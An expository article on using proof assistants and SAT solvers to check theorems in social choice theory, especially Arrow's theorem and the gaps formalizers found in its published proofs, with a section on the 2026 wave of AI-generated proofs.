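# Proof assistants as a check on AI-derived theoretical results in the social sciences

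## Theorems in the social sciences and the programs that check them

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language so that the computer can check every step. Lean, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Mizar are the best known. Mathematicians and software engineers use them most, but they work for any field that proves theorems, including parts of the social sciences. Economists prove theorems about auctions, markets and games, and social choice theorists prove them about voting rules and other ways of turning many people's preferences into one decision. Nipkow's *Social Choice Theory in HOL* describes social choice theory as unknown territory for proof assistants in 2002, when he began formalizing a voting theorem. By 2026 AI systems were writing many proofs, both in ordinary mathematical prose and in the languages of proof assistants.

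### The parts of a theoretical result

A theorist in economics begins with a model, which represents part of the world with mathematical objects. A model of a sealed-bid auction, for instance, may represent each bidder by a single number, the worth of the object to that bidder. The theorist then makes assumptions about how the objects behave, such as that bidders care only about that number minus the price they pay. From the model and the assumptions, the theorist deduces a conclusion. In this example, if the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, no bidder can do better than to bid their true number. Finally, a reading applies the conclusion to the world, for example by telling a government to expect honest bids for its radio licences. The reading can be wrong even if the deduction is correct, because real bidders may collude or may not know what a licence is worth.

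Social choice theory has an older example, small enough to work through by hand. Three voters rank three alternatives from best to worst:

- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A
- Voter 3: C, A, B

When the alternatives are put to a vote in pairs, A beats B with the votes of voters 1 and 3, B beats C with those of 1 and 2, and C beats A with those of 2 and 3. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Whichever alternative the group picks, two of the three voters would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet published this cycle in 1785.

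### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and his successors studied the properties of particular voting rules. In work published in 1951, Kenneth Arrow, who was still a graduate student, instead listed properties that a rule might be expected to have and asked which rules have them all. The notation below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014).

Let X be a set of alternatives and number the voters 1 to n. Write x Rᵢ y if voter i finds x at least as good as y, and x Pᵢ y if voter i strictly prefers x. Each Rᵢ is a weak ordering, which means that it compares every pair of alternatives, allows ties and is transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z). A profile is a complete list ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ of such orderings, one for each voter. Condorcet's three rankings form a profile. A social welfare function f takes a profile and returns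 a relation R on X, the social preference, whose strict part is P. Arrow's five conditions on f are these:

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain (U) | The rule has an answer whatever the voters prefer | Every list ⟨R₁, …, Rₙ⟩ of weak orderings of X lies in the domain of f |
| Social ordering (SO) | The answer is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | f⟨Rᵢ⟩ is a weak ordering of X |
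| Weak Pareto (WP) | If everyone strictly prefers x to y, so does society | If x Pᵢ y for all i, then x P y |
| Non-dictatorship (D) | No single voter's strict preferences always prevail | There is no voter j such that x Pⱼ y implies x P y for all x and y and every profile |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (I) | Society's ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks those two | If Rᵢ and R*ᵢ agree on the pair x, y for all i, then f⟨Rᵢ⟩ and f⟨R*ᵢ⟩ agree on that pair |

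Arrow's theorem is that, if there are more than two alternatives, no social welfare function satisfies unrestricted domain (U), social ordering (SO), weak Pareto (WP), non-dictatorship (D) and independence of irrelevant alternatives (I) together. A theorem that no rule meets every condition on a list is called an impossibility theorem.

Pairwise majority voting fails SO, as Condorcet's profile shows. The Borda count, another familiar rule, violates independence (condition I). It gives an alternative two points for each first place and one for each second place, so on Condorcet's profile A, B and C get three points each, and A and C tie. If the voters' rankings are instead BAC, CAB and BCA, voter 1 still prefers A to C, and voters 2 and 3 still prefer C to A; only B has moved. But A now has two points and C has three, so society ranks C above A. Condition I forbids this change because no voter's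 ranking of A against C has changed.

Many authors call these conditions axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the word can mislead, since Arrow regarded them as value judgments rather than self-evident truths. He accepted that a rule sometimes ought not to satisfy all of them. The word can also confuse here because proof assistants have axioms in the logician's sense, which have nothing to do with voting.

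People who accept the theorem's proof still disagree about what it means for democracy. The political scientist William Riker and his followers take it to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea. Others answer that nobody can reasonably demand all five conditions at once.

### How a proof assistant works

Work in a proof assistant starts with definitions. Bei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EconCSLib*, present a library of economic theory for Lean in which a preference is a relation on alternatives bundled with a proof that the relation is reflexive, transitive and total. With that in place, a profile takes one line:

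`def PrefProfile (N A : Type*) := N → Pref A`

Here N stands for the voters and A for the alternatives, and the arrow means that a profile is a function that maps each voter to that voter's preference.

Next comes the formal statement, which is the theorem as written in the program's language. In the first of the two versions of Arrow's theorem that Nipkow wrote for Isabelle, a preference assigns each alternative a real number, with higher numbers for better alternatives. Weak Pareto then becomes:

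`(∀ i. P i a < P i b) ⟶ F P a < F P b`

In English, if every voter i ranks a below b in the profile P, then the social preference F P also ranks a below b. U and SO are built into the type of F, a function that accepts any profile and always returns a preference, so they do not appear among the hypotheses. In formal statements, a condition that a paper would state separately is often part of a definition, and a reader has to know where to look.

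The proof is a script of commands such as "split into two cases" or "apply this earlier lemma". In Lean, these commands run helper programs that assemble a fully detailed proof, and a separate component, the kernel, checks the result. The online book *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery for building and checking expressions in Lean's logic. The helper programs can be large, and their bugs do little harm, because the kernel rejects a faulty proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives an example in his slides *Lean*. A number is odd if it equals 2k + 1 for some k. Lean rejects an attempt to prove that 3 is odd using k = 2, since 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. The kernel applies the same check whether a person or a program wrote the proof.

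So most of the trust rests on one small program, the kernel. It can still be wrong, and Lean has had a soundness bug, which is a bug that can let a false statement pass. Independent programmers have written other kernels for the same logic, and checking a proof with several of them makes it less likely that a bug in one will lead people to accept a false result.

Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, holds more than 270,000 theorems by de Moura's count, and any new proof can use them. The economics libraries are far smaller. In the summer of 2026, Bei and colleagues reported just over 1,300 theorems and lemmas, including Arrow's theorem, in their library, *EconCSLib*. A second library of the same name, built independently by Garg (2026), appeared at about the same time. The timeline of Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, also lists an economics library from the company Axiom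 in June 2026.

Every proof rests on axioms, principles of logic that the program assumes without proof. Lean's mathematics ordinarily uses three. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second allows a proof to pick an element from any collection that has one. The third concerns grouping objects into classes and treating the members of a class as the same thing. Users may add their own axioms, but doing so is risky. Lean's *Axioms* page shows how a user who declares a false statement as an axiom can then prove that 2 = 5. Lean does not check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest, but it records every axiom that a proof depends on, and a one-line command prints the list.

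The same command reveals missing proofs. A user can write "sorry" in place of an unfinished proof, and Lean will continue as though the proof were complete, because it treats "sorry" as an axiom that proves anything. This is useful while work is in progress, and Bei and colleagues also use it to record open problems. One is whether indivisible goods can always be divided so that nobody envies anyone else's bundle after any single item is removed from it. Lean can check that the problem is well formed even though it has no proof. If a "sorry" remains in a supposedly finished proof, the theorem has not been proved. This is easy to overlook because, according to the Lean language reference, the editor shows blue check marks beside a theorem even if an earlier result it relies on contains a "sorry".

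### What a SAT solver does

Holliday, Norman and Pacuit (2021) name proof assistants and SAT (satisfiability) solvers as two computer-aided methods at the centre of recent work on logic and social choice. A SAT solver is a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true.

Condorcet's cycle makes a small formula. Let p stand for "society ranks A above B", q for "society ranks B above C" and r for "society ranks A above C". The majority votes make p and q true and r false. A social ordering must be transitive, so if p and q are true then r must be as well. Together:

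p ∧ q ∧ ¬r ∧ (¬p ∨ ¬q ∨ r)

Three variables have eight possible assignments, and none of them satisfies the formula. A solver would report the formula unsatisfiable, which amounts to a proof that majority voting yields no ordering at this profile.

Questions about all possible rules involve far more cases. Three alternatives have 13 weak orderings, so three voters can produce 13³ = 2,197 profiles. A rule that satisfies U and SO must choose one of the 13 orderings for each profile, which leaves 13²¹⁹⁷ candidate rules, a number with 2,448 digits and far too many to list. Solvers work with partial assignments instead. When a few choices lead to a contradiction, the solver eliminates every rule that shares those choices at once.

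A proof assistant requires a person or another program to supply the proof, but it can check a theorem about any number of voters. A solver finds the answer unaided, but it works on a formula of fixed size and so covers only a fixed number of voters and alternatives. Extending the result to all larger cases takes a further argument.

### From the world to an interpretation

A machine-checked theorem about society stands at the end of a chain: world, model, informal theorem, formal statement, proof, interpretation. Something can go wrong at every link. For Arrow's theorem the links look like this:

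| Link | What could be wrong | Who or what can check it |
|---|---|---|
| World to model | People's preferences may not be plain rankings, or their strength may matter | Economists and political scientists, with evidence |
| Model to informal theorem | The published theorem may leave out a condition that its argument needs | Theorists and referees |
| Informal theorem to formal statement | The code may define "dictator" or "independence" differently from the paper | A reader who knows both the theory and the formal language |
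| **Formal statement to proof** | **A step may not follow** | **The kernel** |
| Proof to interpretation | The theorem may not support what people say about democracy on the strength of it | Anyone who argues about democracy |

The kernel checks only the step from formal statement to proof, though writing a formal statement often exposes problems in the steps higher up the table. Lean's language reference also separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what its statement means. A proof assistant doesn't assess whether a result is worth having, either. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who points out that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

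The one link in five that a proof assistant checks is the one that takes a human reader longest, since a proof can run to hundreds of pages when its statement takes half a page. It is also where a confident tone can most easily hide a gap. The other links need particular care in economics because, as Bei and colleagues note, a small change in a model's assumptions can turn a true theorem into a false one.

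### Why the question is pressing in 2026

AI models now produce long, fluent proofs faster than referees can read them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports, based on the company's account, that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's earlier warning that some of the unformalized results "could have issues".

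DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release industrial pollution. Since 1979 they have argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing and reusing it, and they now argue that a flood of unread proofs will exhaust the attention this process needs. Formal checking addresses part of the problem, because nobody has to read a checked proof just to find out whether it is valid, but somebody still has to read the theorem's statement. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are far friendlier to the technology, but in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* they also warn that a rush to formalize everything could do lasting damage.

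Economics has seen no flood on that scale. The newsletter writer paulgp counts growth in new economics papers on the preprint server arXiv of 14% a year between 2022 and 2024 and 19% a year from 2024 to 2026. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) describes a fear of good papers with so many appendices that even the most dedicated referee cannot get through them. Referees were already missing errors. Ben Golub, one of the creators of Refine, an AI tool that checks economics papers for errors, says it found problems in at least a third of papers that had already been through referees at top journals. A tool like Refine can point to an error, but it cannot show that a proof has none, which a kernel can do.

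Until recently, translating a paper into Lean took an expert months. Autoformalization, in which an AI system translates informal statements and proofs into a proof assistant's language, has greatly reduced that work. Garg estimates that formalizing one economics paper uses about a week's quota on a $200-a-month subscription. By July 2026 he had formalized 20 papers in full, and the project's current page, under the new name *Applied Modeling Lib*, lists 38, with some 2.4 million lines of Lean. That is too much for a referee to read, so Garg's workflow gathers each paper's definitions and theorem statements, without the proofs, into one compact file for a person to compare with the original. Lean does not check whether the two match, and Garg finds that errors are most common there.

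## Formal proofs of Arrow's theorem and other voting results

People formalized voting theorems by hand for about twenty years before AI systems could do much of the work. Most began with Arrow's theorem, whose published proofs are short, use no advanced mathematics and have had many careful readers. The theorem is therefore a fair test of how much a proof assistant can find in a text that experts already accept.

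### The pivotal-voter proof

Arrow's theorem states that with a finite number of voters and at least three alternatives, any rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto and independence has a dictator. The economist John Geanakoplos gave three brief proofs in a 2001 technical report and published a revised version in a journal in 2005. Nipkow formalized one of them in Isabelle in 2002. Wiedijk did the same in Mizar before he knew of Nipkow's work, as he describes in *Formalizing Arrow's theorem*.

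According to the extremal lemma, if every voter puts an alternative b alone at the top or alone at the bottom of their ranking, society must also put b alone at the top or alone at the bottom, even if voters disagree on which. Suppose society does not. Then it ranks some alternative a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as some other alternative c. Now suppose every voter moves c to just above a. Because b is at one end of every voter's ranking, this does not change how any voter compares a or c with b. By independence, society still ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, so by transitivity it ranks a at least as high as c. But every voter now strictly prefers c to a, so by weak Pareto society must too, which is a contradiction.

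The next step starts with a profile in which every voter ranks b last. By weak Pareto, society ranks b last too. The voters then move b from the bottom to the top of their rankings, one at a time. Once all of them have done so, society also ranks b first. By the extremal lemma, b is never between the top and bottom of society's ranking, so one voter's change must move it from the bottom to the top. This is the pivotal voter, i, and Before and After are the profiles immediately before and after that change.

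Voter i is a dictator over every pair that does not include b. Suppose i prefers a to c in some profile. Now suppose i moves b between a and c, and everyone else moves b to the end where they had it in Before. Every voter then compares a with b exactly as in Before, where society had b at the bottom, so society ranks a above b. Every voter compares b with c exactly as in After, where society had b at the top, so society ranks b above c. By transitivity, society ranks a above c. Moving b changed nobody's comparison of a with c, so by independence society also ranks a above c in the original profile.

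That leaves the pairs that include b. For the pair a and b, let c be a third alternative. By the same argument, c has a pivotal voter j, who is a dictator over all pairs without c, including a and b. Society's ranking of a and b flips between Before and After. If j were not i, j's strict preference between a and b would be the same in both profiles, and society's ranking would have to match it in both. So j is i, and i is a dictator over every pair.

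### The case the prose leaves out

The argument for the extremal lemma moves c above a, so a and c must be distinct. Geanakoplos writes that a, b and c are distinct, but he gives no reason why a and c should be. If b is alone at neither the top nor the bottom of society's ranking, then some other alternative a is at least as good as b, and b is at least as good as some other alternative c. When society ranks a and b as tied, a can fill both roles, and then the move is impossible.

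This matters because the extremal lemma is false with only two alternatives. If two voters disagree about a and b and the majority decides, each voter has b at one end of their ranking, but society has a tie. Majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's conditions when there are two alternatives, so any correct proof of the theorem must use a third, and the extremal lemma is one place where it is needed.

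If society ties a with b, the repair uses another alternative d. If society ranks d above b, then d, b and a can serve as the proof's a, b and c. Otherwise society finds b at least as good as d, and a, b and d can serve instead. Nipkow needed about 20 lines for this. Wiedijk needed 25 in Mizar to prove that there are alternatives a and c, different from b and from each other, with b between them in society's ranking, ties allowed. The prose proof assumes without proving that a and c differ, which Wiedijk's version states as `a <> c`. Using a Mizar utility that flags superfluous references, Wiedijk also found three places where the proof uses the assumption that there are three alternatives: this repair, the choice of c in the last step, and a point in the search for the pivotal voter where two alternatives would be enough.

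Liang's *A Formalization of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* uses Lean 4 to formalize a different proof, published by Ning Neil Yu in 2012. Voters switch one by one from preferring a over b to preferring b over a, and the pivotal voter is the first at whose switch society stops strictly preferring a. This is easy to overstate, and a comment in Liang's code says that society "flips" to b at that point. Lean checks only the formal statement beneath the comment, which is weaker because it allows a tie. The proof still works because a later step shows that society strictly prefers a to some c. Since society ranks b at least as high as a, it must also strictly prefer b to c.

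### From Mizar to Lean

Wiedijk's file has 1,121 lines and took him about a week, including two days on a first attempt that he abandoned. He fixes a finite set of voters and a finite set of alternatives, and represents preferences as relations that allow ties. The theorem itself takes up 442 lines. Most of the rest sets up the theory of orderings or derives a variant in which society may have ties but the voters may not. The longest part of the main proof takes 178 lines to show that a pivotal voter exists, while a prose proof needs little more than the remark that the change must happen somewhere. The three referees who reviewed the file for Mizar's library did not need to check the argument. They objected to the number of section headings, the notation and Wiedijk's decision to write his own definitions of orderings.

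To his surprise, Wiedijk also had trouble finding the right formal statement. At first he took weak Pareto to mean that if everyone finds b at least as good as a, then so does society. The theorem is false under that reading, because a rule that ranks all alternatives as tied at every profile meets the conditions and has no dictator. The proof worked once he stated the condition with strict preferences.

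Nipkow's formalization of the same proof takes 350 lines, plus about 100 lines of preliminary lemmas. He describes the Mizar version as roughly three times as long and attributes the difference to Isabelle's greater automation, but the gap is much smaller if one counts only the lines devoted to the theorem. Because he represents preferences as utilities (numbers attached to the alternatives), he can reorder alternatives by arithmetic. He moves b to the top by assigning it the highest number in use plus one, or between a and c by assigning it their average. Isabelle can do much of this reasoning automatically.

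The two versions differ subtly in how they treat ties. Nipkow's formal independence condition for this proof compares two profiles only by which voters rank a below b. If a voter goes from a tie to preferring a, the condition treats the two profiles as alike, because the voter ranks a below b in neither. It is therefore stricter than Arrow's condition. It excludes, for example, a dictatorship in which a deputy decides whenever the dictator is indifferent. Arrow's theorem covers that rule and Nipkow's formal statement does not, but little is lost, because every rule omitted in this way is a dictatorship anyway. Wiedijk considered the shorter condition, saw that it was more restrictive and used the longer one.

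Nipkow also formalized another of Geanakoplos's proofs, in 300 lines. He represented preferences as strict orders without ties, written as sets of pairs, and found that the number of alternatives need not be finite. From this version he derived the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns rules that pick a single winner. A voter can manipulate such a rule if, at some profile, they can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. By the theorem, a rule that can elect any of at least three alternatives and that no voter can manipulate is a dictatorship.

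Nipkow derives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's theorem by turning the rule for picking winners into a rule for ranking. The new rule ranks a above b if a wins when both are moved to the top of every ballot, with their order on each ballot unchanged. Nipkow proves that these comparisons form an ordering and satisfy weak Pareto and independence, so by Arrow's theorem the ranking has a dictator. He then shows that the same voter dictates the winner. The derivation was only 20% shorter than his direct proofs of Arrow's theorem, although textbooks often present Gibbard–Satterthwaite as a corollary.

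Peter Gammie based his Isabelle proof of Arrow's theorem on Amartya Sen's 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. According to Wiedijk, he finished it in December 2006. *Arrow's General Possibility Theorem* (Gammie 2026), the current edition, is 46 pages long and covers Arrow's theorem, Sen's liberal paradox and May's theorem. It represents preferences as relations that allow ties and assumes a fixed population. Sen's proof of Arrow's theorem looks for the smallest group of voters that can get its way on some pair of alternatives when everybody else opposes it. If the group had two or more members, one could split off a single member, build Condorcet's cycle from the resulting blocs of voters, and find a smaller group with the same power. The smallest group is therefore one person, and the proof shows that this person is a dictator.

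Much of Gammie's labour went into building profiles, which he described in one of his notes as "just tedious". In a prose proof, an author can write "consider a profile in which j prefers x to y to z" without specifying the rest. In Isabelle, Gammie had to define a complete ranking for every voter, including the alternatives that play no part in the argument, and then prove that each one was a ranking.

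Proving the liberal paradox involves several cases. Suppose two people each have the final say over one pair of alternatives, as they might over purely private matters, and the rule satisfies weak Pareto. Let the first person prefer x to y, the second prefer u to v, and everybody prefer v to x and y to u. Society then ranks x above y, y above u, u above v and v above x, so every alternative loses to another and there is no best choice. But the two pairs may overlap, and Gammie's proof goes through seven cases to cover every way they can.

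May's theorem is more favourable to majority rule. With two candidates, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike and responds to every change of mind in a candidate's favour. Li (2022) proved this in Rocq in *Formalizing May's Theorem*. The main argument supposes that x gets more votes than y, but the rule elects y. If every vote is reversed, the rule must elect x, because it treats the candidates alike, even though x now has fewer votes. If just enough voters then switch from y to x to restore the original totals, x still wins, since the changes favour x. This election differs from the original only in who cast which vote, which cannot matter if the rule treats voters alike, so x should have won the original election too.

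May's paper had a fourth condition, that the rule give exactly one result for every profile. Li left it out because every function in Rocq does so by definition. Li's first version relied on the law of excluded middle, a foundational axiom that Rocq does not assume, but review showed that a slight rewrite could avoid it. Li describes the paper as the first documented formalization of May's theorem, but Gammie's Isabelle version is older.

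In these projects the candidates stay the same. Holliday, Norman and Pacuit (2021), in *Voting Theory in the Lean Theorem Prover*, wanted to state conditions that compare elections with different voters or candidates. One example is independence of clones, which says that if no voter ranks anyone else between the members of a group of candidates, removing one member should not change which candidates outside the group win. In their library a profile's type, `Prof V X`, names its voters V and candidates X. Removing candidate b yields a profile of a different type, whose candidates are the members of X other than b. A voting method is a function that works for every choice of V and X, so the same method applies to both profiles.

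Holliday and colleagues used Split Cycle, a recently proposed voting method, as their test case. Under Split Cycle, one candidate defeats another if their majority over the other candidate is larger than the smallest majority in every cycle that contains both. In Condorcet's cycle all three majorities are the same size, so no candidate defeats another and all three win. The researchers verified that Split Cycle satisfies about ten standard conditions, of which independence of clones was the hardest to prove. Much of the work was proving basic facts about paths and cycles that Lean's library lacked. They caught some omitted assumptions in a draft of the paper on Split Cycle, such as that a set is not empty. The paper had also assumed that each voter has a strict ranking, but they found that most of its results hold for any voter preferences. Only the Pareto condition required that no individual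 voter's preferences form a cycle.

| Formalization | Program | Source of the proof | Size | Preferences | Voters and alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedijk | Mizar | Geanakoplos, pivotal voter | 1,121 lines | Relations, ties allowed | Fixed, both finite |
| Nipkow, first version | Isabelle | Geanakoplos, pivotal voter | 350 lines plus 100 of lemmas | Utilities | Fixed, both finite |
| Nipkow, second version | Isabelle | Geanakoplos, pairwise neutrality | 300 lines | Strict orders | Fixed, voters finite |
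| Gammie | Isabelle | Sen's 1970 book | 46 pages, three theorems | Relations, ties allowed | Fixed, voters finite |
| Li | Rocq | Standard proof of May's theorem | Not given | For, against or indifferent | Finite voters, two candidates |
| Holliday and colleagues | Lean | Paper on Split Cycle | Not given | Any relation | Varying |

Other researchers use proof assistants to build voting rules as well as to check them. *Verified Construction of Fair Voting Rules* presents Isabelle modules that users can combine, with theorems about which properties carry over from the parts to the whole. One rule built this way is sequential majority comparison, in which alternatives meet in a series of majority votes. It comes with an automatically generated proof that it is monotone, meaning that extra support never hurts a winner. Kirsten (2025) lectured on this approach in December, in *Proof Composition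 and Refinement of Voting Systems Using Isabelle/HOL*.

### Missing steps, wrong proofs and false theorems

"An error in the proof" can mean at least three things: a step is missing from an otherwise sound argument, the argument is wrong but the theorem is true, or the theorem is false.

Besides the missing step in the extremal lemma, Nipkow found others in the second proof he formalized, which depends on a lemma called pairwise neutrality. The lemma says that if each voter ranks a against b in one profile as they rank a′ against b′ in another, then society also ranks a against b in the first profile as it ranks a′ against b′ in the second. The usual argument moves a′ next to a and b′ next to b, which causes problems when a is the same alternative as b′, or b the same as a′. Geanakoplos's 2001 report did not cover those cases, and Nipkow wrote to him about them in July 2002. The 2005 version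 covers the case in which both coincidences occur, but not the case in which only one does. That case follows from the others, because one can get from the pair (a, b) to the pair (b, c) by way of the reversed pair (b, a).

Noam Nisan's 2007 textbook chapter proves a version of the same lemma, and its argument comes closer to being a wrong proof of a true theorem. It begins by assuming, "without loss of generality", that a′ and b are different, and Nipkow could not see how this covered the case in which the second pair is the first one reversed. Nisan replied that the case could not arise, but his reason would hold for a lemma about a single profile, and this one is about two. Nipkow classifies this as a missing case too, but filling in details would not be enough to fix it, because the assumption does lose generality. Nisan also calls the last step of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite proof "obvious",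 but Nipkow found that in Nisan's setting it needs another small proof by induction.

The best precedent for a false theorem is Arrow's own 1951 statement, which Holliday and colleagues list among published claims that counterexamples later disproved. It fails when there are more than three alternatives. The corrected version assumes unrestricted domain, which means that a voting rule must allow every combination of rankings of all the alternatives. In Julian Blau's formulation of the original, a rule had to allow every combination for some three alternatives but could restrict how voters ranked the rest. Eichinger (2009) quotes Blau's 1957 verdict that the theorem "is in fact false in general" and sets out his counterexample in *"A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare" (1950)*, a set of seminar slides on Arrow's first article on the subject.

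Blau's example has four alternatives, a, b, c and d, and at least three voters, one of whom he calls Glutton. Voters may rank a, b and c as they like, but each must put d either above all three or below all three, and everyone else must put d at the opposite end from Glutton. The rule follows Glutton on a, b and c, and follows the others on d. The result is always a proper ranking, and society's ranking of any pair depends only on how the voters rank that pair. There is no dictator, since Glutton always loses on d and the others have no say on a, b and c. The pivotal-voter argument fails here because it has to place one alternative between two others, and no voter may place d between a and b. Anyone formalizing the 1951 version would have had to prove that the rule still allowed each rearranged profile, and would have been unable to.

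Two more claims on Holliday and colleagues' list come from the same literature. Nicholas Baigent published a variant of Arrow's theorem with a weaker independence condition in 1987, and Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly showed in 2000 that the variant fails for three candidates. The philosopher Richard Routley wrote in 1979 that the standard proofs of Arrow's theorem were, "like the original proofs, invalid". He offered repairs and an extension to infinitely many voters, but Blau refuted the extension in a review.

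Formalizers have nonetheless repeated the claim that Arrow's theorem extends to infinitely many voters. Wiedijk writes that dropping the requirement of finitely many voters makes no difference to the theorem, and Gammie credits Routley with relaxing it. Both men's checked theorems are correct because they include the requirement as a hypothesis. The pivotal-voter argument depends on it, because if infinitely many voters switch one at a time, they never reach the profile in which all of them have switched, and there may be no single voter whose switch flips society's ranking.

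### How serious the gaps were

Wiedijk found no "real errors" in Geanakoplos's proof, only some omitted cases that were trivial once he had noticed them. Nipkow asks readers to see his work as an experiment rather than a hunt for faults, and he still prefers the informal proofs for conveying the main ideas. On this view, any competent social choice theorist could easily have filled the gaps, and they did not put the published results in doubt.

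That is right about the theorem, which nobody involved doubted, but it understates the problems with the proofs. Wiedijk had studied Geanakoplos's argument carefully before he turned to Mizar, and he had not expected the missing case. The pairwise neutrality lemma is stronger evidence, because the experts knew that something was wrong with it. Geanakoplos revised the lemma and still left out a case, and Nisan defended his version with a reason that did not apply. The repairs were easy, but the authors needed someone to tell them exactly which case was missing.

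Blau's correction mattered, though social choice theorists disagreed about how much. Murakami (1961), in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, accepts that Blau had "justly criticized and revised" the theorem, but argues that the criticism is less serious than it looks. Murakami also objects that the revised version rests on much stronger assumptions and so seems to lose much of its practical significance. The issue is how much disagreement a voting rule must handle before Arrow's conclusion applies to it, which matters to anyone who cites the theorem against a real institution.

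Blau, Campbell and Kelly found the false theorems by hand. The formalizers found gaps in published proofs of these classical results, but the theorems themselves were true. Although these results were among the most closely read in the field, several of the mistakes went uncorrected for years.

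## Impossibility theorems found by SAT solvers

Wiedijk, Nipkow and the others who formalized Arrow's theorem started from an existing proof, but researchers using a SAT solver can start from just a list of conditions and a small number of voters and alternatives. They write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some voting rule for that many voters and alternatives meets every condition. Any satisfying assignment the solver finds describes such a rule. If the formula is unsatisfiable, no such rule exists, and the researchers try to prove, usually by induction, that none exists for larger numbers either. Tang and Lin (2009) were the first to use this method, in *Computer-aided proofs of Arrow’s and other impossibility theorems*.

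### Arrow's theorem with two voters and three alternatives

Arrow's theorem is trivial with one voter and false with two alternatives, so the smallest case of interest has two voters and three alternatives. Tang and Lin exclude ties from the ballots and the result, which leaves six rankings: ABC, ACB, BAC, BCA, CAB and CBA, with the best alternative first. Two voters can produce 6 × 6 = 36 profiles. A rule picks one of the six rankings for each profile, so there are 6³⁶ candidate rules, or about 10²⁸. A computer that tested a billion rules a second would need more than 300 billion years to check them all.

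In the encoding that Geist and Peters, in *Computer-aided Methods for Social Choice Theory*, suggest for this case, there is one variable for each profile and each ranking that society might have there, which makes 36 × 6 = 216. Let v(P, ABC) be true if the rule returns ABC at profile P. The formula is a long list of clauses, which are variables or negated variables joined by "or", and an assignment has to satisfy every clause. Some clauses only ensure that the rule returns exactly one ranking at each profile. At P, one clause requires at least one of the six:

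v(P, ABC) ∨ v(P, ACB) ∨ v(P, BAC) ∨ v(P, BCA) ∨ v(P, CAB) ∨ v(P, CBA)

Fifteen more, such as ¬v(P, ABC) ∨ ¬v(P, ACB), forbid any two at once.

The clauses for the conditions are easiest to follow on three of the 36 profiles:

| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Both voters agree on | Rankings that unanimity allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | ABC | BCA | B above C | ABC, BAC, BCA |
| Q | CAB | BCA | C above A | BCA, CAB, CBA |
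| S | ACB | CBA | C above B | ACB, CAB, CBA |

Unanimity is Tang and Lin's name for weak Pareto. At P both voters rank B above C, so society must as well, and three one-variable clauses exclude the other rankings:

¬v(P, ACB), ¬v(P, CAB), ¬v(P, CBA)

Over all 36 profiles, unanimity alone cuts the number of candidates from 6³⁶ to 6¹⁸, or about 10¹⁴.

Independence links one profile to another. Voter 1 ranks A above B in both P and Q, and voter 2 ranks B above A in both, so society must rank A and B the same way in both. Two of the clauses are:

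¬v(P, ABC) ∨ ¬v(Q, BCA)

¬v(P, ABC) ∨ ¬v(Q, CBA)

There are several thousand clauses of this kind, but a person can follow the main argument by asking what society's ranking is at P. Suppose it is BAC, a compromise between the two voters. Each voter ranks A against B, and A against C, the same way in S as in P, so independence requires society to do the same. At S, society must therefore rank B above A and A above C. Unanimity also requires it to rank C above B. No ranking can meet all three requirements, so society's ranking at P cannot be BAC.

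If society's ranking at P is ABC, voter 1 prevails on A against B. The two clauses above then exclude BCA and CBA at Q and leave only CAB, which is again voter 1's ranking, so voter 1 also prevails on C against B. More steps of this kind extend the result to the other pairs, until society's ranking matches voter 1's at all 36 profiles. If society's ranking at P is BCA, the same reasoning makes voter 2 the dictator. Exactly two of the 10²⁸ rules therefore satisfy the clauses so far, and both are dictatorships. Two last clauses, with 36 negated variables each, require society's ranking to differ from voter 1's at some profile and from voter 2's at some profile, which makes the formula unsatisfiable.

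Tang and Lin checked the case in two ways, each of which took less than a second. First, they ran a search that builds a rule one profile at a time and backtracks as soon as the rule violates a condition, which returned the two dictatorships. Second, they ran a SAT solver on a formula with 35,973 variables and 106,354 clauses. This formula was much larger because they had translated it from a general logical language for social choice. Their version of the theorem is narrower than Arrow's in that it doesn't cover rules that sometimes leave two alternatives tied.

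### From the small case to the theorem

The rest of the proof consists of two lemmas about rules that satisfy unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship. The first is that if such a rule exists for four or more alternatives, one also exists for one fewer alternative. The second is that if such a rule exists for three or more voters, one also exists for one fewer voter. Applying the lemmas repeatedly shows that if such a rule existed for 50 voters and ten alternatives, one would also exist for two voters and three alternatives, but none does.

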